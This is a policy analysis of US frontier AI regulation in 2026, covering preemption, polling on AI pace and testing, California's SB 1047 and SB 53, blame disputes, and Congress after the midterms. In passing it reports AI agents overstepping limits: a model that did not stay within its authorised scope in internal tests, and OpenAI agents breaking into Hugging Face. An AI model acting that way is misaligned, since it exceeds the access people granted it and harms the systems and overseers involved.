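Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also insists that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the regulations. thezvi agrees and would let federal law override state law on frontier safety only as narrowly as possible. Ball's 2025 draft would have paused state rules for three years.

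Companies have a fair complaint if 50 states demand slightly different paperwork about the same model, but this is a better argument for common forms and definitions than for stopping a state from acting in an emergency that the federal government has ignored. State shutdown powers would still have wide effects, because a company that cannot reliably tell where its users are might have to withdraw a model everywhere to comply with a California order, much as Anthropic did when it could not identify foreigners.

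### What do the companies' own pauses prove?

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Opponents of regulation can cite these decisions as evidence that companies will hold back dangerous models even if no law requires it.

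Amodei, by contrast, sees the delay as a trial run for a rule that would bind everyone. He hopes Anthropic's experience will show legislators how pacing could work, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Some critics do not believe the delay was really voluntary. One post that Hot Air reproduces claims Anthropic missed its schedule and called the result restraint. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a similar reading of Amodei's September essay, as marketing before the company sold shares. That motive fits the November announcement less well, because Anthropic had already listed its shares by then. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have published evidence about the original schedule. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question if Anthropic let them report what they found.

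The GPT-6.1 decision is better evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch over a safety problem, but it does not show how long such restraint lasts. By early December, thezvi was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or it may have accepted more risk as competitors moved ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have had to judge whether the new model's safeguards were adequate.

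Competitors also kept launching models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In his essay, Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that pauses alone loses much of its lead each time, and a pause short enough to preserve most of that lead may be too short to solve a serious problem.

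## Has the issue become polarised, and who is blamed for it?

Each of the two House bills introduced in July had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. That summer, investors, bloggers and officials blamed one another for wrecking American AI policy. People use "polarised" to mean that experts and activists disagree about what the government should do, that the parties take opposite sides, or that rival camps have come to dislike each other, whether or not they disagree.

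### Experts, activists and their quarrels

Experts disagree about open weights and about approval before release, but they don't divide neatly into camps for and against control. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described a split among the president's supporters in the industry. Some investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access. Mark Pincus, the founder of Zynga, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complained that it is hard to build with "a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, worried that developers would game whatever benchmarks the rules relied on.

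Opinion was largely united when the White House began deciding which customers could have GPT-5.6. In the posts he had read, thezvi did not see anyone defend the policy.

The hostility was still obvious. thezvi had called the policy terrible, but others who disliked it blamed him for it because he had warned about AI and asked for laws. Marc Andreessen taunted him for getting what he wanted, then deleted the post. thezvi answered that Andreessen was the person most responsible for the government's lack of expertise. The two sides were fighting over a policy that neither would defend, which made this a clear example of what political scientists call "affective polarisation", or dislike between camps.

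Most of the evidence for this hostility comes from posts on X, where a few angry people can look like a large group. It would take repeated surveys of researchers, investors and lobbyists to show whether they think worse of each other than they did in 2023.

### What do voters want?

In a video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours about the new Congress, Wiblin said that four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules. He also said that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, compared with 2% who think it is advancing too slowly.

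The four-in-five figure appears to come from a 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup asked people whether they preferred to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The parties were close, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans choosing the rules.

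This is good evidence that voters don't want speed at any price, but weak evidence about release control. Gallup did not say which rules it meant, so someone who cares only about data privacy could have chosen the same answer as someone who fears a rogue AI. The survey also predates Mythos. When asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% wanted independent experts and only 48% wanted the government.

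Wiblin's numbers on the pace of AI are close to those in several of the main polls from February to September, but don't exactly match any of them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% and 2% for February. YouGov (2026) asked its question in early May and repeated it at the end of that month and in July. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

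| Poll of US adults in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow | Democrats saying too fast | Republicans saying too fast | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 2% | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 1% | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 2% | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 8% | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The fall from 71% to 63% in the share saying "too fast" is probably an artefact of how the polls treated people who were unsure. The answers in the first YouGov poll add up to 100%, so it seems to have left out this group, which makes up over a tenth of the later samples. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 71% in early May, 74% at the end of the month and 71% in July. The government shut down Fable 5 and restricted GPT-5.6 between the last two polls, and the public's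 view of the pace of AI hardly changed.

The party gap may be growing. By late September, Trump was publicly resisting calls to slow down, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the 22-point gap comes from a different pollster, which also found more people who thought AI was moving too slowly. Confirming a trend would require the same pollster to ask again.

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania is a better test of change because it asked largely the same people the same question twice. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports about 1,300 adults' answers in February–March and again from 16 June, four days after the Fable directive, to 19 July. The share saying the government had done "too little" to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Among Democrats it rose from 77% to 80%, and among Republicans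 from 53% to 58%, so the parties did not move apart.

The panel did change its mind on another issue. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% overall, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. This may be because people can see data centres from the road, whereas few of them had ever used Fable 5.

### Polls about testing before release

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the poll closest to the dispute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, after Trump's order and just before the Fable directive. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Among Democrats, 64% supported a formal review process before release, as did 66% of Republicans.

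Across eight questions, support for federal oversight varied moderately with wording, from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. More Republicans than Democrats supported national-security testing (65% to 56%), so a security argument may appeal to voters who would dislike the same test if officials called it consumer protection. Support for compulsory review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

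There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. The institute works on AI policy full time, and it recruited respondents from opt-in web panels, which represent the public less reliably than the random samples used by Annenberg and AP-NORC. Its most striking result, that 86% want a guaranteed off switch, comes from asking people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. People tend to agree with such statements, especially if nobody mentions a drawback.

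An earlier poll measured support for something like licensing. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% favoured safety standards together with approval by a government board before deployment, including 74% of each party. Only 7% preferred no regulation. But respondents who wanted the standards without the board's approval had to choose both or neither, so the poll probably overstates support for licensing.

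Annenberg found a gap of more than 20 points between the parties, while the AI Policy Institute found almost none. One likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge what "the government" had done, and Republicans were running it. The institute asked about a rule without saying who would enforce it.

Other surveys fit this explanation. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, but the parties differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. In Pew's 2026 study, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Some Democrats may therefore want compulsory testing but not want Howard Lutnick to decide who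 passes.

Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. The September AP-NORC poll found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### Would party labels change their minds?

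Agreement between the parties might not survive a campaign in which their leaders took opposite sides. In spring 2026, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* emphasises that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But when the same survey asked about regulation without naming a politician, the gap was only 24 points. The two questions measure different things, so the comparison is only a hint of how party labels could affect opinion.

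A survey experiment could test how firmly Republicans and Democrats agree on mandatory testing before release. Researchers would tell a random third of respondents that Trump supports it, tell another third that leading Democrats support it, and tell the rest nothing about who supports it. If Republicans and Democrats gave different answers depending on what they had heard, the present agreement would be fragile.

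The nearest experiments do not test what happens when a party leader endorses a rule. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether people excuse misconduct by their own side. It told them that one party or the other had used AI deceptively, and also asked about regulation and a moratorium on powerful AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, asked people to reflect on an aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among four organisations.

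Non-experimental evidence is mixed. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election. One suggested reason was that people like a new technology better when their own party is about to govern. The paper warned that AI could become politically polarised, as climate science has. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports a study in which voters were already dividing along party lines, though much of the study concerned responses to job losses.

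Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 and found them split by party on AI regulation, though the split showed some sign of narrowing. In a University of Maryland study, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats still favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons after weighing arguments for and against it. The opposing arguments were good, but they did not come from Donald Trump, so the study doesn't show whether Republican support would hold if he opposed the treaty.

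Politicians could attach party labels to the issue at any time, but so far they have sent mixed signals. Wiblin points out that Trump opposes binding rules, while the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have been leading the push for action.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

People who blame the AI safety community for the bad feeling usually point to California's SB 1047, a bill introduced in 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*.

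SB 1047 covered only the largest models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that developers would have had to take reasonable care in writing and following a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version of it, pay for a yearly outside audit and be able to shut the model down. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, adds that they would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and tell the attorney general about each new deployment within 30 days. If a violation led to harm, the fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a later violation.

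The bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it did not require them to get permission before a release. That ban was one reason people fought over the bill so fiercely. Brookings thought the bill mostly clarified a duty of care that developers already had under ordinary liability law. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations disagreed, arguing that California should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of how companies develop models, and that the bill would damage innovation.

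Anthropic took a middle position. It offered to support the bill if legislators let companies design their own safety plans and held them liable when a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener welcomed most of its proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement that could begin before any harm occurred. The legislature accepted some of the changes, replacing a planned regulatory agency with a nine-member board, and Anthropic later told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

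SB 1047, a Democratic senator's bill, set activists and companies against each other but did very little to divide Republicans from Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, opposed it, and Elon Musk, who was then campaigning for Trump, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

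After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener turned its recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The bill passed with votes from both parties, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to disclose the most critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. A California State Assembly analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it does not prescribe particular standards.

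SB 53 was easier to pass partly because it left out SB 1047's compulsory audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Supporters of SB 1047 can say that their failed bill led to the working group and then to a law. Critics can reply that a modest transparency bill might have passed a year earlier if nobody had first tried for more. Neither side can prove what would have happened, but the same senator got SB 53 through the same legislature a year after the veto, so SB 1047 cannot have ended the community's influence in Sacramento.

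### The argument over blame

The argument about SB 1047 resumed in June 2026, as people looked for someone to blame for the government's improvised controls. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI reportedly argued that the safety community had plenty of money and talent but failed to produce standards a government could use to decide on a release, and that it had used up its political capital on SB 1047. The AI researcher Adrien Ecoffet replied that everyone else had either done nothing or worked against such standards. He also asked why the people who had most wanted regulation now opposed the form it had taken.

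Many safety advocates answered Ecoffet's question by saying that they had asked for published rules and got a phone call from Lutnick. The question is more awkward for those who welcomed Trump's June order. thezvi had written that people should be happy about the order compared with the alternatives, although he thought it gave the executive "essentially unlimited leverage". Three weeks later he attacked the executive's actions. When a critic who posts as SE Gyges pointed this out, thezvi called it a fair challenge, but replied that he had warned about exactly this kind of abuse and that the realistic alternative to the order was no procedure at all.

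That reply is mostly convincing, because the order's procedure did not yet exist when officials restricted GPT-5.6. But he had accepted a risk of abuse in return for a procedure, and the abuse happened in June, before the procedure was in place.

thezvi spent more effort on a different accusation, that safety advocates had given the government the idea of seizing control by talking so much about danger. His reply, in the post on GPT-5.6, was aimed at Andreessen, the investor Martin Casado and others, and did not name Achiam. He compared the accusation to blaming the people who warned about Covid-19 in January 2020 for the lockdowns that followed. They had asked for preparation, governments did nothing, and when the virus spread, officials improvised badly. Quieter warnings would not have stopped the virus, and in his view they would not have stopped officials from reacting to models that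 could break into computers.

The comparison works well against anyone who thinks the danger was only rhetoric, but less well for Anthropic, which built the model it was warning about. It also doesn't answer Achiam, who complained about what safety advocates had failed to build, because a warning can be correct without a usable plan behind it. thezvi's account of the missed chances is nearly the reverse of Achiam's. He counts SB 1047 and Biden's order among the opportunities to regulate in ways that were hard to abuse, and thinks the country wasted them.

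### Did usable standards exist by June 2026?

A lot of material existed, but none of it told an official when a model with Fable 5's abilities was safe to release.

| Available by June 2026 | What it offered | What it left undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Levels of danger at which a developer promised stronger safeguards | The company judged its own safeguards and could rewrite the framework |
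| CAISI's voluntary agreements | Government testing of unreleased models | What result would count as a pass |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Any required level of safety |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A documented decision that a model's risks were acceptable | The developer set its own criteria, and the code did not bind American officials |
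| Trump's June order | A classified test of hacking ability | Officials still had to write the test, and the order set no standard for release |

Achiam's complaint is therefore accurate if read narrowly. The central question in the Fable 5 dispute was how hard it should be to bypass a model's filters, and there was no agreed number for that. Safety researchers could have proposed one, even if companies and officials then argued about it.

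They could not have made a pass mark binding, though, and they were badly placed to set a sensible one, which requires access to unreleased models and knowledge of how real attackers use them. Developers had the most of both. CAISI had some, and it could have published guidance based on its testing at any time if its superiors had wanted that. Congress could have made such guidance compulsory. Trump instead revoked Biden's order, and three days later signed another that effectively ended the testing requirements, as Platformer recounts. When his White House objected to wider access to Mythos in the spring, it had no specific authority to block a deployment, according to Transformer.

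SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from NIST and the federal AI safety institute, and the attorney general to consider the quality of a company's protocol when something went wrong. A law like that gives people a reason to write detailed standards, because companies want to know what will protect them in court. Outside audits would have begun in January 2026. They might not have produced a rule for bypasses by June, but officials would have had more to work with. Ecoffet is more persuasive on this point, although "did nothing" is unfair to CAISI and to the companies that wrote frameworks.

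Government records could show which explanation is right. They would strongly support Achiam's account if Commerce looked for a release standard in the week of 9 June and found nothing it could use. If CAISI or Anthropic offered a test and officials ignored it, the trouble was political. The public evidence leans towards the political explanation, since the government had spent weeks testing Fable 5 before launch and then sent a directive that cited no test result.

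Evidence on whether quieter warnings from Anthropic in the spring would have helped is harder to find. The closest comparison is GPT-5.6, which came from a different company. A source told Axios, in a passage thezvi quotes, that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That suggests officials were responding to the model's capabilities, though they had already learned what to look for from Anthropic's warnings about Mythos.

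## Did the range of policies Washington would consider widen, and why?

The argument over blame doesn't explain why the government wanted a say over releases. In early 2025 the same administration had been removing the few existing federal rules. Two ideas from political science, both called windows, help distinguish what Washington became willing to discuss from what it did.

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can propose without ridicule. It is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Overton thought that politicians mostly stay inside the window, and that think tanks and campaigners move it by changing what the public will accept. A policy can remain inside the window for decades without becoming law.

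John Kingdon's idea of a policy window is about when a law or rule actually changes. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three developments that usually happen separately: officials come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections or public moods change the politics. Policy can change when all three come together, but this window is usually short. It can close because people forget the event that opened it, or because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done little.

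The Overton window is hard to measure. A member of Congress can introduce a bill at almost no political risk, so a bill by itself shows only that one member was willing to propose it. A proposal from a president's adviser or a party leader is stronger evidence because that person has more to lose.

### Where things stood in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Transformer). At that point the White House rejected even a duty to report test results, so it was far from considering a requirement for approval before release.

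Congress was more open to regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that amounted to licensing. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), developers of advanced AI would have had to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, or pay $1 million a day. The department would also have recommended ways to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Dean Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

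Politicians in Washington were already discussing licensing before Anthropic announced Mythos. Senators of both parties had liked the idea of an AI agency in 2023, and a Republican had put approval into a bill about six months before the announcement. In 2026, people inside the White House began to raise the idea too, starting with Kevin Hassett, who made a comparison to drug approval. Very little of what they and others proposed has become law.

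| Policy | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 | In law by early December? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | More agreements, then Trump's June order | No statute, and testing is still voluntary |
| Official approval before release | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Hassett suggests it, and Amodei proposes a version in November | No |
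| Federal power to stop a model in an emergency | No specific power | The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | No, though Commerce used export law against Fable 5 |
| A ban on superintelligence | A demand from campaigners outside Congress | A bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | No |

### Two readings of the June order

In early June, Transformer and CSIS drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same order. Transformer thought it had settled whether government should regulate the most powerful models. CSIS thought it showed that accelerationists "still rule the roost" and that worries about Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little. CSIS pointed to the order's opening line, which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

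Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Transformer compared the order with January 2025, when Trump was abolishing disclosure rules. CSIS compared it with the weeks before the signing, when officials were discussing compulsory review. The order could therefore be a large shift from the policy of January 2025 and still fall well short of compulsory review.

CSIS was probably right to expect that the order itself would change little in practice. But ten days later Commerce cut off foreign access to Fable 5, and by the end of the month OpenAI was waiting for officials to approve its customers. On 30 June the intelligence firm Stratfor titled its assessment *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). If accelerationists still dominated policy on 2 June, they had lost control of an important part of it before July.

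Transformer's claim that "you can't not regulate AI" is harder to test, because almost any official action would seem to confirm it. A stronger version, that governments impose stricter rules as models become more capable, doesn't fit the record since June well. Models kept improving through the autumn, but the harshest known federal measure is still the Fable directive, and at the end of September the White House settled for a voluntary accord. Dangerous capabilities seem to prompt officials to act, but the same capabilities could lead to a phone call, a classified test or a law.

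### Which causes fit the order of events?

The capabilities of Mythos are the explanation that best fits the timing. Trump's administration is not known to have restricted the release of any model in its first 14 months. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, officials were talking about licensing and drafting an order. The later report that they stepped in over GPT-5.6 because it was "Mythos-like" is also consistent with this explanation.

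OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, when officials were already alarmed about Mythos. GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos in the UK's test, yet nobody is known to have tried to stop its release. Officials may not have had the means to judge it in time, or they may have reacted to Anthropic's warnings as much as to what models could do. The models' capabilities were probably necessary for the shift, but somebody also had to bring them to officials' attention.

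Safety advocates had been making the same argument since 2023, so their work cannot explain why the White House changed course when it did. It does help explain what officials did next. Kingdon argues that proposals must exist before a problem arrives, because officials in a hurry use what is already available. CAISI, which signed the testing agreements of May 2026, began in 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. Trump's Commerce Department renamed it and changed its mission in 2025 but kept it open. Without it, officials would have had fewer testers and no existing agreements to extend.

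The safety community's influence had limits. The NSA's classified test of hacking ability reflects the habits of intelligence agencies more than anything the community had designed.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began before Mythos, so it could have contributed to the Fable directive, but it cannot explain the whole shift. The May draft covered every developer, and Anthropic supported it. The government also treated OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, in much the same way. Stratfor points out that on 26 June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were both going only to organisations that the government had approved.

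A grudge against Anthropic might still explain why it got a binding letter on a Friday evening while OpenAI got talks and a request. But a request was also easier in OpenAI's case because it had not yet launched its model. Officials might also have restricted GPT-5.6 to look even-handed after being so hard on Anthropic, and only internal records could rule that out.

Public opinion is a poor explanation for the sudden change in the White House. Most Americans already wanted more regulation, their views hardly moved in the months when policy changed most, and CSIS thought the change left the administration at odds with voters. The approaching election may have made voters' views matter more, and they had a clearer effect on Congress. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes lawmakers as under increasing pressure from voters to curb AI or slow it down.

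OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, too late to have influenced what officials did in June. But Wiblin thinks the break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than any other events to build support in Congress afterwards.

Even so, the attack did not produce the main bills. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act predates the attack's disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from early June. The attack gave existing proposals a vivid problem to solve, much as Kingdon would expect. It also changed what people wanted in them. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, asked for new language in the FRONTIER Act on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September two House members, one from each party, cited the Hugging Face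 attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to develop standards for finding and controlling AI agents.

The change is therefore better understood as two shifts than as the result of one cause. Mythos prompted the White House to shift in the spring, though existing institutions and possibly a grudge affected how it acted. The incidents and the election prompted Congress to shift from July onwards, just as the president was becoming less willing to go further.

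### Movement in both directions

Within a day of Trump's order, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had long dismissed the risks of AI, was urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk." Transformer attributed the change to Republicans' need to follow the president. If that were the only reason, Cruz should have reversed his position again when Trump did.

Trump's change came on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace. On Truth Social, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as writing that all the country needed was a "SMART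 PRESIDENT". Two days later, WLRN still listed Cruz as a sponsor of a revived AI safety bill, along with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, a small sign that some Republicans had their own reasons for supporting it.

Congress did not act that month either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, while some House Democrats wanted him to postpone the pre-election recess until members passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems in an emergency.

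Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy in October, had also rejected a pause. He told CNBC that other countries would carry on, and said, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he said in the same interview that existing laws on consumer protection and product liability could deal with AI's harms. He compared his approach to aviation, where the country had promoted flying and safety together. The comparison supports his opponents' case more than his own, because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

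Trump and Clayton rejected binding rules and a slower pace, but the White House did not return to its February 2025 position. It kept its testing framework, and on 3 December it agreed dates with the companies that had signed its accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they meet those dates, the White House can argue that a law is unnecessary, which is one of the ways Kingdon thought a policy window could close.

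### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting independents who vote with them. They won their 260th House seat on 3 December after a recount in Minnesota, making the division 260 to 173 (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). Run-offs on 12 December will decide two Louisiana seats (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*).

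The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes the same way.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None | – |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

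After the latest election results, Congress would need 30 House Republicans to override a veto, down from Wiblin's figure of 40, or 28 if Democrats win both run-offs. The Senate is now clearly the harder chamber, because a quarter of its Republicans would have to defy the president.

It is easy to imagine four Republican senators voting for an AI bill, since Hawley, Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action. Democrats are less certain to vote together, and the bill would need another Republican for each Democrat who votes no. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found the party split in June between compromise and sweeping rules, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democrats still differ on licensing, liability and taxes.

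It is also unclear whether voters gave Democrats a mandate on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on who should test AI models. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) says the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign. Wiblin, who wants strong AI laws, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash.

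Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, "and then at some point we'll probably make deals". Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump can be persuaded on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day". If so, Trump could come round to signing a bill, but he could just as easily go back on a promise to sign one.

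### What Congress has proposed since the election

Some of the new proposals would have been politically unacceptable in 2025 to anyone expecting to hold power. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said the day after the election that her party's first priority should be a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. David Sacks had promised in June that Trump would never allow such an agency. Sanders will reintroduce his ban in January. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and could send executives to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

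Maria Cantwell's plan is more moderate and may matter more because she is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She wants enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest route to a vote, but its authors disagree about it. Jay Obernolte said House Republicans hoped to pass the AI bill he co-wrote in the summer before they lose their majority on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version adds audits and disclosure for AI that helps to build other AI. It would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. That would satisfy Amodei and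 many Democrats, but it gives up much of what companies hoped to get from a federal law.

Democrats can also take some steps without Trump's signature. Committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas. The Senate can reject nominees for posts that deal with AI. Hearings could establish what officials told Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and whether the secret framework lets a company refuse to take part.

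The three bills closest to becoming law would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and do not concern AI releases. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A year earlier Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed. The new bills had been ready for months when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The scandal gave the bills the political support they had lacked.

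Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the money (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). That slightly overstates the case, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though it was the only veto Congress overrode in his first term. A future rule on AI releases would have a better chance in a defence bill than on its own, provided both parties already wanted it.

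Wiblin doubts that such workarounds will produce rules strong enough to slow the race. He thinks getting those rules will take another shock at least as big as Hugging Face. He advises people to draft good legislation now, because after a disaster there will be little time to think and most of the legislators involved will know much less about AI.

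## Which coalitions do the responses reveal?

Neither Democrats nor Republicans can easily pass a federal AI law alone, so the outcome depends on which groups can work together. These groups form different alliances on different issues. The table gives the positions of some prominent people and groups, and a dash means a position is unclear or unstated.

| | Compulsory testing before release | Power to halt a release without a statute | Limits on open weights | Slowing development | Federal law overriding state AI laws |
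| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Sacks | Against | Defended its use on Fable 5 | Against | Companies may, without new rules | For |
| Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group | – | – | – | Against rules that "unduly" delay AI | For |
| Signatories of the open-weights letter, jointly | – | – | Against "premature" limits | – | – |
| OpenAI | Open to it | Not as a long-term default | Against "premature" limits | Prepare for it | For |
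| Anthropic | For | Against | No ban, but the same tests as closed models | For, if others do too | States may go further in most areas |
| Dean Ball | Prefers transparency and audits | Against | – | Prepare for it | Proposed a three-year pause on state rules in 2025 |
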